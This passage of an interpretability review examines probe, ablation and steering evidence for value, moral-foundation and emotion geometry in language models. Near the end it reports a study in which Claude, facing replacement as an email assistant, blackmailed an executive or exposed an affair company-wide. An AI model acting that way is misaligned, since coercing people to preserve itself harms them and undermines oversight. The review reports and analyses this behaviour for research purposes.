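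In GPT-2's activations for the years 1900 to 1999, the order of the years along the curve had a rank correlation above 0.99 with the calendar, but recent years were farther apart. Distances along the curve matched a logarithmic scale counted back from 2019, the year of GPT-2's release, with a correlation of 0.99. Modell and colleagues also found that the days and months in Mistral 7B, which look like circles in two dimensions, bend through a third.

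The argument about loops offers little support for a value circle. Any ten distinct points can match ten separate values, so continuity doesn't constrain how the points are arranged. Evidence for a circle has to come from the distances between the points or from texts that blend neighbouring values.

### Whether a textual origin makes the circle less real

If word statistics alone can produce a circle, a circle in a transformer may reflect the training text more than the model. Writers may mention tradition and conformity together because the same political debates involve both. A table of word counts would then contain the circle, and so would a model whose choices don't depend on any value.

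On the other hand, a language model learns nearly everything it knows about values from text. The circle of months comes from counts of which words appear together, but those counts follow the seasons. The circle survives even when the counts for pairs of months are removed, because many other words also vary with the time of year. Schwartz's circle itself summarizes correlations in people's answers. Karkada and colleagues also point out that models use this kind of geometry in calculations, for instance when Claude uses it to determine where to break a line.

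Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different claims. If the shape comes from text, the model may still have learned how values relate in human writing. But a textual origin weakens the claim that the model's own priorities form a circle, because the text would produce the same shape whatever the model prioritises.

Karkada and colleagues studied time and geography, so their results don't show whether words for values follow the same rule. A researcher can check this by computing M for words such as "loyalty", "ambition" and "obedience". If M predicts the probe matrix better than Schwartz's circle does, including where the probes deviate from the circle, word statistics are the better explanation.

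### Shapes inherited from related concepts

A shape may also belong to a different concept that the model represents in the same directions. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, using two-digit addition and multiplication. They recorded activations at the final equals sign in GPT-J 6B, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B. They asked four questions about each of 108 concepts, such as a digit, a carry or the answer. A "cell" in their results is one combination of model, task, layer, concept and preprocessing.

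| Stage | Criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Decodability | The concept's mean activations differ more than under 99% of 1,000 label shuffles | 1,445 of 1,620 cells without preprocessing |
| Shape | A named shape beats a smooth cubic curve by at least 5 nats | A ribbon or torus has the most support in 1,438 of 1,457 fits |
| Ownership | The shape's lead over the cubic curve grows after removal of related concepts | 253 of 1,330 cells (19%) |
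| Causal use | Removing the shape's directions changes the answer's score by at least 0.5 logits more than removing random ones | About 42% of the 1,330 cells |

A nat is a unit of evidence on a logarithmic scale, and 5 nats mean that the data are about 150 times as probable under the named shape. The threshold rises to 10 nats when there are six or fewer values. The candidate shapes included a line, a plain circle, an ordinary helix, a ribbon (here, a helix whose radius changes with the value) and a torus, which combines two circles.

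The ribbon has five adjustable features and the torus four, while every other candidate has three or fewer, which may partly explain why these two shapes did so well. With thousands of problems, extra features can raise the evidence by capturing any stable difference between the means, even if the means do not lie on a ribbon. A smooth curve with five features would have been a fairer comparison. The threshold excluded little, since the median lead among the best-supported shapes for the main concepts was 10,866 nats.

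To test ownership, Kumar and colleagues listed the related concepts for 46 of the 108 concepts before running any experiment. They then removed the directions of those related concepts from the activations and fitted the shape again. They counted the shape as owned if its lead over the cubic curve grew, and as inherited otherwise. They counted it as inherited in 1,077 cells (81%).

For some concepts, the removal must leave nothing because of how the arithmetic works. In 23 × 17 = 391, the last digit depends only on the product of the ones digits, 3 × 7 = 21. The only products of two digits that end in 1 are 1, 21 and 81, so the mean activation for answers ending in 1 is a weighted average of the means for those three products. The directions for the last digit therefore lie within the span of the directions for the ones-digit product, and removing that product removes them too. The last digit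 of a multiplication answer was inherited in all 30 of its cells. None of the 217 cells for answer digits and carries had a shape of its own.

The 81% is the share of shapes counted as inherited, which is not the share that disappeared. A shape counted as inherited even if it kept most of its lead, and one that the removal did not affect would have counted too. The rule can also misclassify shapes. Removing a related concept may remove part of the concept under study and make an owned shape look inherited, while an inherited shape can look owned if a related concept is missing from the list.

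The sum of the two tens digits in GPT-J is a clear example of a value with its own shape. At layer 20, removing both digits from the activations removed 70% of the variance, yet the ribbon's lead grew from 29,580 to 55,758 nats. Removing the ribbon's directions from the original activations lowered accuracy by 35.5 percentage points.

Only 46 of the 1,330 cells passed all four tests. These cover 26 distinct combinations of model, task, layer and concept, because Kumar and colleagues repeated the analysis under three kinds of preprocessing. Owned shapes affected the model's answer about as often as inherited ones (41% and 42%), so ownership and use need separate tests.

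### Related concepts to remove for values

For value probes, the researcher has to draw up a new list of related concepts. These are reasonable candidates:

| Related concept | How it could produce part of the circle | Texts for estimating its directions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Benevolence and universalism sound good, and power sounds bad | Praise and complaints about films or food |
| Topic | Security and conformity both come up in debates about crime | Neutral reports on each topic |
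| Formality | Texts about tradition are solemn, and texts about pleasure are casual | One message in formal and casual wording |
| Emotional intensity | Texts about stimulation are excited, and texts about security are calm | Calm and excited accounts of one event |

To remove these directions, the researcher replaces each activation x with x − RRᵀx, where the columns of R are perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions, and then recomputes the value directions and their fit. Suppose benevolence is (1, 0, 2), power is (0, 1, −2), and the third coordinate is sentiment. The cosine between the two values is −0.8. Removing the third coordinate changes it to 0, so all the apparent opposition came from sentiment.

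The other nine values should not be on the list. The ten centred value directions add up to zero, so removing the other nine would always remove benevolence too, and every value would look inherited. The contrast between personal and social values should also stay off the list, because it is one of the dimensions of Schwartz's circle.

A drop in fit after removing sentiment is ambiguous. Sentiment may have produced the circle, but people may also regard benevolence as good because of what benevolence is, so removing sentiment may remove part of the value's meaning. A second check, without removing anything, is to use texts that praise each value as often as they condemn it. The circle is most convincing if it appears in both analyses.

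### Steering, ablation and patching

To find out whether the model uses a direction, the researcher has to change the activations. If h is an activation and the columns of P are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the directions under test, the usual interventions are:

- Steering adds a multiple of a direction d, giving h + c·d.
- Ablation replaces the part of h along P with its average, giving h − PPᵀ(h − h̄), where h̄ is the mean activation.
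- Patching replaces that part with the one from another input, giving h + PPᵀ(h′ − h), where h′ is the other input's activation.

Concept erasure is a form of ablation that aims to remove all the information a linear probe could use. For a yes-or-no concept, removing the difference between the two group means is enough to prevent any linear probe from doing better than guessing on those examples. A nonlinear probe, or the model itself, may still recover the concept.

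Any large enough change to an activation can disrupt the output, so the researcher should repeat the intervention with random directions. For steering, these should have the same length as the value direction. For ablation, they should carry as much variance as the value directions, which is a stricter control than matching only the number of dimensions. Five random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space contain about 0.1% of the variance on average, so removing them has very little effect. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their random directions match the number of dimensions but not the variance.

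In their experiments, ablating all the directions of a concept's probe lowered accuracy by 12.6 percentage points on average. Ablating only the directions the shape occupies, at most five, lowered it by 7.7 points, or 61% as much. The shape's directions therefore matter to the answer, but the probe also found useful information outside them.

Patching can make a model appear to use a direction that it does not use on ordinary texts. Suppose an activation's first coordinate is 2 for benevolent texts and 0 for neutral ones, but no later layer reads it. Later layers do read the second coordinate, which is 0 for every ordinary text. A researcher replaces a neutral activation's component along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 with that of a benevolent activation. The neutral activation changes from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and the output may change through the second coordinate, a pathway that ordinary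 texts never use.

Random directions do not reveal this illusion, as Kumar and colleagues point out, because they rarely line up with both coordinates. Patching the whole activation reveals it in this example, because the result is (2, 0) and the output stays the same. If patching a small subspace has a larger effect than patching the whole activation, the researcher should suspect a dormant pathway.

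An ablation with no effect is also inconclusive, because the model may contain a second copy of the information. To show that a representation is necessary, the researcher would have to remove every copy at once.

### Moving an activation around the circle

Steering one value at a time, as researchers have done with preferences, tests that value's direction but not how the values are arranged, since ten directions at right angles to one another could all steer perfectly. If the values form a circle, steering towards benevolence should also strengthen universalism and weaken achievement, and some researchers test this.

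The researcher should measure these side effects in the model's writing rather than in probe scores. If two directions have a cosine of 0.8, adding one raises the other probe's score by arithmetic alone. Raters can also create apparent side effects, since they may see universalism in any text that is kind. Their ratings of ordinary benevolent texts show how large this effect is.

A stronger test moves an activation around the circle. The researcher finds the plane in which the ten value directions vary most, with perpendicular unit vectors p₁ and p₂ as the columns of P, and changes h to

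h − PPᵀ(h − h̄) + r(cos θ·p₁ + sin θ·p₂)

This sets the activation's position in the plane to angle θ at distance r from the average and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. As θ increases from power's position, the text should express security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism in turn, then self-direction and the remaining values until it returns to power. Along a straight path from power to universalism, which passes through the centre, power should fade and universalism should grow without tradition dominating at any point.

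*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) uses interventions of this kind, which move activations along a fitted shape. According to Kumar and colleagues, such experiments show that the output depends on the shape but do not compare it with other named shapes.

That comparison is essential for values, because a circle built from unrelated directions can also produce the right order, though only weakly. Suppose the ten directions have length 1 and are all at right angles. A step of length 1 towards power would then contain only √(2/10) = 0.45 of the power direction, rather than all of it as on a true circle. The researcher should therefore compare the effects with those of steering along each value's own direction, and repeat the test in planes built for shuffled orders.

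Leaving a value out makes the test harder to pass. The researcher finds the plane without any benevolence texts, then moves activations to the gap between tradition and universalism. If the ten directions were at right angles, the plane would contain no part of the benevolence direction, and the output should not become more benevolent. If it does, the researcher has correctly predicted from the other nine values where the model represents benevolence.

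## Four published value geometries checked against these tests

Four recent papers compare directions in a language model's activations with a theory from psychology. Two use Schwartz's circle, one uses Moral Foundations Theory, and one uses the valence and arousal of emotions. Each runs only some of the tests that such a comparison needs.

### Seven ways to steer towards twenty values

Abootorabi and colleagues compared seven steering methods. For each of 20 values, they sampled 200 questions, built a direction from 90% of them and kept the rest for testing. Four methods start from the difference between activations on answers that express the value and on neutral answers. The other three derive a vector from the model's output, by training it or by simulating a training step. Some methods rotate an activation or move it in several small steps instead of adding a vector, so the researchers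 represented every method by the average change it makes to the activations.

The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-9B. The fit is the rank correlation with the equally spaced circle, and the gain is how many percentage points more often the base model picks the answer that expresses the value.

| Method | Source of the direction | Fit, base model | Fit, instruction-tuned | Gain, base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
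| SAS | Difference in sparse-autoencoder features | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.0 |
| CAA | Difference in means | 0.46 | 0.24 | 11.7 |
| SphericalSteer | Rotation towards the difference in means | 0.40 | 0.20 | 9.4 |
| ODESteer | Small steps that raise a classifier's score | 0.27 | 0.21 | 9.7 |
| BiPO | Training on preferred and rejected answers | 0.12 | −0.01 | 8.9 |
| OPT | Training to make the right answer likelier | 0.11 | 0.06 | 9.6 |
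| COLD-Steer | One simulated training step | 0.03 | −0.06 | 5.5 |
| No steering | Mean activation on answers that express the value | 0.22 | 0.13 | |

The study has two clear strengths. The theory fixed the order of the values in advance, and the researchers chose the layer by how well it separated the two kinds of answer, without using the fit to the circle.

The paper's p-values are a weakness because they come from an ordinary two-tailed test that treats the 190 pairs as independent. The appendices contain no relabelling test. SAS on the base model, the best fit in the table, has a reported p-value of about 10⁻¹³ and would probably pass a relabelling test. If the similarity matrix contained nothing but a split into two groups of ten values, only 10 of the 92,378 possible splits would correlate with the circle at more than 0.5, so the p-value would be about 0.0001. That is still small,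 but it is about a billion times the reported figure. On the same assumption, ODESteer's fit of 0.27 would have a p-value of about 0.01 instead of 0.0001.

Passing a relabelling test would not show that the measured directions form a circle either, because a simple split between personal and social values fits the circle at least as well as those directions do. The paper does not test that split, but it does test the coarser target based on groups of values, which SAS fits less well, at 0.39.

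Three further samples test whether the result depends on the texts. CAA's fit on Qwen was 0.44 with 200 new questions per value and 0.46 with paraphrased questions and answers, so neither the choice of questions nor their exact wording explains the result. The third sample favoured arguments labelled with only one value, though only about half of its texts had a single label. On that sample, CAA's fit fell to 0.32 and SAS's to 0.31.

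Abootorabi and colleagues attribute the fall to the different mix of texts, because the fit of the raw activations also fell, from 0.22 to 0.12. But both fits would also fall if arguments shared between neighbouring values had produced part of the original fit. A sample of only single-label texts would help separate the two explanations.

The raw activations may also be a weaker baseline than they look. Their cosines were only 0.0009 higher for closely related values than for opposed values, compared with a difference of 0.40 for SAS. Such a small difference suggests a large shared component kept all the raw cosines close to 1. If so, some of the advantage of the steering directions comes from removing that component.

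On Llama-3.1-8B, the four methods based on activation differences again fitted the circle better, at 0.31 to 0.50 compared with −0.05 to 0.11 for the three based on the model's output. However, the three best-fitting methods also steered better on this model, gaining 18 to 20 points compared with 6 to 8 for the output-based methods. Noise in the weaker vectors could explain both their poor fit and their small effect. ODESteer is a partial counterexample, since it gained only 6.6 points but still had a fit of 0.31. The cosine between vectors built from separate samples would show how noisy each method is, but the paper does not report it.

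Larger models fitted better. CAA's fit rose from 0.25 on Qwen3.5-0.8B to 0.46 on Qwen3.5-9B, and from 0.13 on Gemma-3-1B to 0.41 on Gemma-3-12B. The ranking of model families is less certain, because the paper reports two figures for CAA on Llama-3.1-8B without explaining the difference. Its comparison of models gives 0.37, which is below Qwen3.5-9B, and its comparison of methods gives 0.50, which is above it.

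### Does steering one value move its neighbours?

Abootorabi and colleagues also tested how steering towards one value affects the other 19, which is the most direct test of the circle in any of the four papers.

For each of the 380 ordered pairs of values, the researchers steered towards the first value and measured the change in accuracy on questions about the second. Some directions raise accuracy on all questions, and accuracy on some values is easy to raise, so they subtracted the average for each steered value and each measured value. They then averaged the remaining changes at each distance around the circle, from one step to ten.

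On Qwen, the rank correlation between closeness on the circle and this average effect was 0.33 to 0.83 for the methods based on activation differences and 0.08 to 0.20 for the others. On Llama, it was 0.43 to 0.99 for the difference-based methods and below zero for the others. A rank correlation over ten averages has to reach about 0.65 to be significant at the usual threshold, so the highest figures are good evidence that steering spreads to neighbouring values, while the lowest are weak evidence.

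The spread could still come from shared texts. If one argument appears under both caring and concern for all people, a direction built for the first value may work on questions about the second because that argument was used to build it. The researchers repeated their geometric analysis on the new samples, but not the transfer experiment. Each value also had only about 20 test questions, so one different answer would change its accuracy by about 5 points.

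They argue that a method's fit to the circle predicts this spread better than its steering gain does. Across seven methods and two models, the rank correlations with one measure of transfer were 0.84 for fit and 0.78 for gain. That gap is too small to interpret with 14 data points, especially as CAA and SphericalSteer use the same mean difference. A second measure of transfer, based on the groups of values, gave a larger gap of 0.18.

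The paper repeats the geometric comparison on moral foundations, using 200 Reddit comments for each of six foundations. The theory sorts the foundations into two groups. For CAA, cosines between foundations in the same group were 0.10 higher than cosines between foundations in different groups, on both models. The gap was 0.001 or 0.002 for raw activations and between −0.03 and 0.03 for the three methods based on the model's output. This result has no p-value. Six of the seven same-group pairs are among the binding foundations (loyalty, authority, purity and proportionality), so the CAA gap mostly reflects how similar those four are to one another.

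### Ten values with and without a prompt

*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* computes two directions for each of the ten values, one from a model's unprompted answers and one from its answers when instructed to hold the value. Each direction is a difference in mean activations, averaged over all the tokens of an answer. The paper then extracts a "shared axis" for each value, the single direction that best captures both.

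They plotted the ten shared axes at layer 14 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The first two principal components held 72.5% of the variance. Ten perpendicular directions of equal length would have only 2/9 (22%) of their variance in any two components, so the axes lie much closer to a plane than unrelated directions would. This doesn't show that the values form a circle, because three tight clusters would also lie in a plane.

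An appendix gives the Procrustes fits:

| Model | Values compared | Shared axes | Random perpendicular directions | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Four groups | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Four groups | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Four groups | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ten values | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Ten values | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
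| Llama-3.1-8B | Ten values | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

The fits for the four groups look high, but random directions fit nearly as well, and four groups are too few to give a statistically significant result.

For the ten values, two of the three models barely beat random directions. The researchers describe the match as significantly better than chance, mainly because all three models beat the shuffled labels. The confidence intervals for shuffled labels are very narrow, about 0.16 to 0.18, because they are for the average over many shuffles. A single shuffle can score far higher or lower.

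The appendix does not give the relevant figure, which is the share of shuffles that fit at least as well as the real order. About one in eight sets of ten perpendicular directions would reach 0.29 on a random plane, so the best of the three results has a p-value of roughly 0.13. That result is compatible with either a weak circle or no circle.

A further comparison supports the view that the shared axes carry information about values. For each value, the researchers took the axis along which the prompted and unprompted directions differ, then ran the same analysis on these ten difference axes. The first two components held notably less of the variance, and the axes did not form a circle, so the method does not produce a circle from every set of ten directions.

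### Steering with the two kinds of direction

The steering results in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* are much stronger than the geometric ones. The researchers added each direction to Qwen2.5-7B's activations and gave the model Schwartz's questionnaire, which asks how similar the respondent is to a described person, on a scale from 1 to 6. In English, the unprompted directions raised the target value's score by an average of 1.86 points and the prompted ones by 2.44. The directions came from English text, but they also raised scores on questionnaires in Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean, by averages of 1.3 to 2.7 points.

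These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same questionnaire to choose the layer and the steering strength. When the model answered in its own words and GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 10, each kind of direction raised the score by about 1 point.

Tests other than questionnaires gave consistent results. In text-based games that record harmful behaviour, steering towards power made the model seek more power and break more rules, while steering towards benevolence reduced both. This fits Schwartz's theory, which places power and benevolence on opposite sides of the circle, but it would fit a single good–bad axis equally well.

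Removing the component shared by the prompted and unprompted directions left a prompted remainder that raised questionnaire scores by 1.62 points over the five languages and an unprompted remainder that raised them by only 0.47. Much of the prompted remainder concerns obedience more than values. Subtracting the unprompted direction from the prompted one gave similar differences for all ten values, with an average cosine of 0.48. Adding the average of these differences made models much more willing to follow system prompts that told them to answer harmful requests. Value directions built only from prompted answers would therefore all include a compliance component, which would raise every cosine between them.

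The paper also compares logistic regression probes with differences in means. The probes classified the answers well, with an F1 of about 0.95, but their weights steered the model less effectively. On Qwen, the average increase for unprompted directions was 1.72 points with probe weights and 2.41 with differences in means. For prompted directions, it was 1.87 and 2.84, respectively.

### What six moral foundations share

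The main result in Reblitz-Richardson's paper is the average cosine between the six foundations, not the missing groups. He compared it with the same average for six non-moral concepts: sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. All figures are for probe weights in OLMo-2 1B.

| Concepts | Comparison texts | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Six moral foundations | A matched neutral partner for each text | 0.26 |
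| Six non-moral concepts | A matched neutral partner for each text | 0.013 |
| Six non-moral concepts | One shared pool of 40 neutral texts | 0.53 |
| Six moral foundations, before training | A matched neutral partner for each text | 0.06 |

The second row is the important control. The probes for non-moral concepts were just as accurate, had the same number of training pairs and used the same kind of neutral text, yet their directions were almost at right angles. The method alone therefore does not explain what the moral directions share. The figure for a shared neutral pool is twice the moral one, so an average of 0.5 from such a pool would not be evidence of a common moral component.

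The last row is the control for training. Before training, probe accuracy was at chance and the average cosine was close to zero. The average rose to 0.34 within 5,000 training steps, then slowly fell to 0.29 by step 36,000, while accuracy stayed at 96% to 98%. The average cosine was similar in a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo and in a model built from many specialised subnetworks.

The foundations may share emotional content rather than morality. Sentences about cruelty, betrayal and desecration are also emotional, unlike their neutral partners. The six non-moral concepts included sentiment, but a single emotional concept cannot reveal a component that six emotional concepts would share. Reblitz-Richardson himself says the missing control is a set of emotional but non-moral concepts with matched neutral texts.

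The size of the shared component is also uncertain, partly because it depends on the estimator. At the first layer, the average cosine between foundations was 0.41 with differences in means and 0.22 with probe weights. For the same foundation, the two estimators' directions had a cosine of about 0.7 with each other. Noise may also lower the measured average. In the later layers, most probes retrained on resampled pairs had a cosine of 0.80 to 0.85 with the original probe. If probe weights behave like differences in means, this corresponds to a reliability of about 0.5, and the average cosine without noise would be closer to 0.5 than to the measured 0.26.

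In the test for the predicted groups, exact p-values ranged from 0.40 to 0.80 across the layers, and the theory's split ranked fourth of ten at best. The test could not have reached significance, but the measured gap was also tiny. Cosines within groups were at most 0.007 higher than those across groups, and at many layers they were lower.

In a second experiment with far more statistical power, Reblitz-Richardson trained probes for 15 kinds of dilemma, one for each pair of foundations. In one example, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller, which sets care against authority. At layer 13, the probe directions for two kinds of dilemma had an average cosine of 0.27 if they shared a foundation and 0.20 if they didn't. A permutation test that relabelled the 15 kinds gave a p-value of 0.0001, and the difference had the same sign at every layer. So the directions carry information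 about which foundations are involved, although two dilemmas about authority will also share words such as "protocol" and "orders", which could raise the cosine too.

The replication on outside texts is weaker than it appears. It used 30 published vignettes, five for each foundation, and again found positive cosines between foundations, averaging 0.42 to 0.62 depending on the layer. But it compared all the vignettes with one shared neutral baseline, the design that gave a cosine of 0.53 for unrelated concepts. Each foundation's direction also had a cosine of only 0.07 to 0.21 with the direction for the same foundation from the paper's own sentences. Estimates from five vignettes are very noisy, which explains some of this low similarity. It would help to know whether these same-foundation cosines are higher than the cosines between different foundations across the two datasets.

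The steering results are preliminary. In the 7-billion-parameter model, removing a foundation's direction disrupted text about that foundation more than text about the other five, and adding it affected that foundation more as the strength increased. Reblitz-Richardson did not test random directions for comparison, and the largest effects came at strengths well outside the model's normal range. He does not claim that the model uses these directions.

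### Emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) studied emotions instead of values, but unlike the other studies, theirs has a target measured independently in people. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, with a character who feels that emotion. They averaged Claude's activations over each story from the 50th token onwards, where the emotion should be apparent. The direction for an emotion is its average minus the average over all emotions. They then removed the main components of activations on unemotional text from these directions to reduce the influence of ordinary variation in content.

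The first principal component of the 171 directions ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism, and explained 26% of the variance. The second separated calm, reflective emotions from angry or playful ones and explained 15%. An earlier study included human ratings of valence and arousal for 45 of the emotions. Across those 45, the first component correlated with valence at 0.81, and the second correlated with arousal at 0.66.

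Chance is very unlikely to explain either correlation, because randomly relabelling the 45 emotions would typically give correlations within about 0.15 of zero. Centring alone does not explain the opposition between joy and sadness, because with 171 directions it forces the average cosine only to −0.006. However, 59% of the variance lies outside the plane, and at some layers arousal was spread over the second and third components.

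Sofroniew and colleagues do not find the match surprising and treat it as a sanity check on their directions. They expect that a simple embedding model applied to the same stories, or even to the emotion words, might show a similar structure. Running that model would have shown how much of the arrangement comes from the text.

Other tests make it less likely that the directions respond only to vocabulary. In one, a user reported taking a painkiller, and only the size of the dose changed between prompts. The direction for terror became more active when the dose was dangerous, mostly in later layers.

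They also found that emotions can have a similar arrangement in different sets of directions. They used dialogues to build one set for the emotions of whoever is speaking and another for those of the other person. The two directions for the same emotion were nearly at right angles, but the similarity matrices of the two sets closely agreed. This agreement is stronger evidence of a stable arrangement than a single matrix would be, although both sets came from the same dialogues.

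### What steering with emotions changed

To test whether the directions affect choices, Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64, which ranged from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud the elderly. They converted the choices into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. Activities that activated the "blissful" direction tended to score high (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" direction tended to score low (−0.74).

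They then steered only at the tokens naming half of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised the steered activities by an average of 212 points, and adding "hostile" lowered them by an average of 303. These changes would move a steered activity's chance of being chosen over one that started with the same rating from 50% to about 77% with "blissful" and about 15% with "hostile".

The researchers repeated this with 35 emotions. The size of each emotion's steering effect correlated at 0.85 with how well that emotion had predicted Claude's choices. This is better evidence than success with one direction, because it tests a range of predictions and the emotions act as controls for one another. But the predictions vary mainly from unpleasant to pleasant, so the experiment supports the valence axis and provides little evidence about arousal.

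A second experiment used a simulated company in which Claude, acting as an email assistant, learns that it will soon be replaced and that the executive responsible is having an affair. Without steering, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs of one such scenario. Adding the "desperate" direction raised the blackmail rate and adding the "calm" direction lowered it. Subtracting each direction had the opposite effect.

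When "calm" was subtracted most strongly, Claude often emailed the whole company about the affair. This did not count as blackmail, so a fall in the measured blackmail rate could have hidden worse behaviour. "Desperate" and "calm" also differ in both valence and arousal, so comparing them can't show which of the two matters.

### Where the results agree and conflict

| Test | Abootorabi and colleagues | *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* | Reblitz-Richardson | Sofroniew and colleagues |
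|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Equally spaced circle of 20 values | Circle of ten values or four groups | Two groups of three foundations | Human ratings of 45 emotions |
| Stability | Fit repeated on new samples | Bootstrap interval for the fit | Bootstrap cosines for each direction | Similar matrices across layers and speakers |
| Comparison with chance | Ordinary p-values, no relabelling | Average fit of shuffled labels, no p-value | Exact relabelling, lowest possible p 0.10 | Correlations too high for chance with 45 emotions |
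| Rival or control concepts | A coarser version of the same theory | Axes of difference between prompted and unprompted | Matched non-moral concepts | Clusters, not compared with the plane |
| Check on the text | Paraphrases | Random directions only | The model before training | Prompts that differ in one number |
| Steering | Effects on the other 19 values | Effects on the target value | Own foundation against the other five | Effects of 35 emotions on choices |

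The two studies of Schwartz's values seem to disagree. Abootorabi and colleagues found a moderate fit that is unlikely to be due to chance, while the Procrustes fits in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* could easily be. Instruction tuning may explain part of the gap. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* tested only instruction-tuned models for this comparison, and Abootorabi and colleagues found that the fit of differences in means fell from 0.46 to 0.24 after instruction tuning. The studies also used different statistics. A correlation over all pairs uses every dimension of the directions, but a Procrustes fit uses only two and can miss a circle that lies partly outside them. Applying both statistics to both sets of directions would show which explanation is right.

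The results are compatible if models represent one or two broad contrasts among values much more clearly than the order within them. In Claude, the strongest contrast among emotions was between pleasant and unpleasant ones. A similar good–bad axis among values could produce a moderate fit to the value circle, high variance in the first two components, and opposite steering effects for power and benevolence. Neither comparison with Schwartz's circle includes a second fit with such an axis removed.

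The conflict over moral foundations is harder to explain. Abootorabi and colleagues found a gap of 0.10 between pairs within groups and pairs across groups, and Reblitz-Richardson found almost none. Centring the directions explains little of this, because it would enlarge his biggest gap only from 0.007 to about 0.011. The estimator is not the reason either, because he also found no groups when he used differences in means. But the two papers use versions of the theory that group fairness differently. They also use different texts. Abootorabi and colleagues used Reddit comments, while Reblitz-Richardson used short, matched sentences, and people who write about loyalty online may often use the same vocabulary to write about authority. Running both sets of texts through one model, with one version of the theory, would separate these possibilities.

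The papers' results are more consistent on steering. Directions can change behaviour even when they fit a theory poorly, as the trained vectors did on Qwen, or when their arrangement is barely distinguishable from chance.
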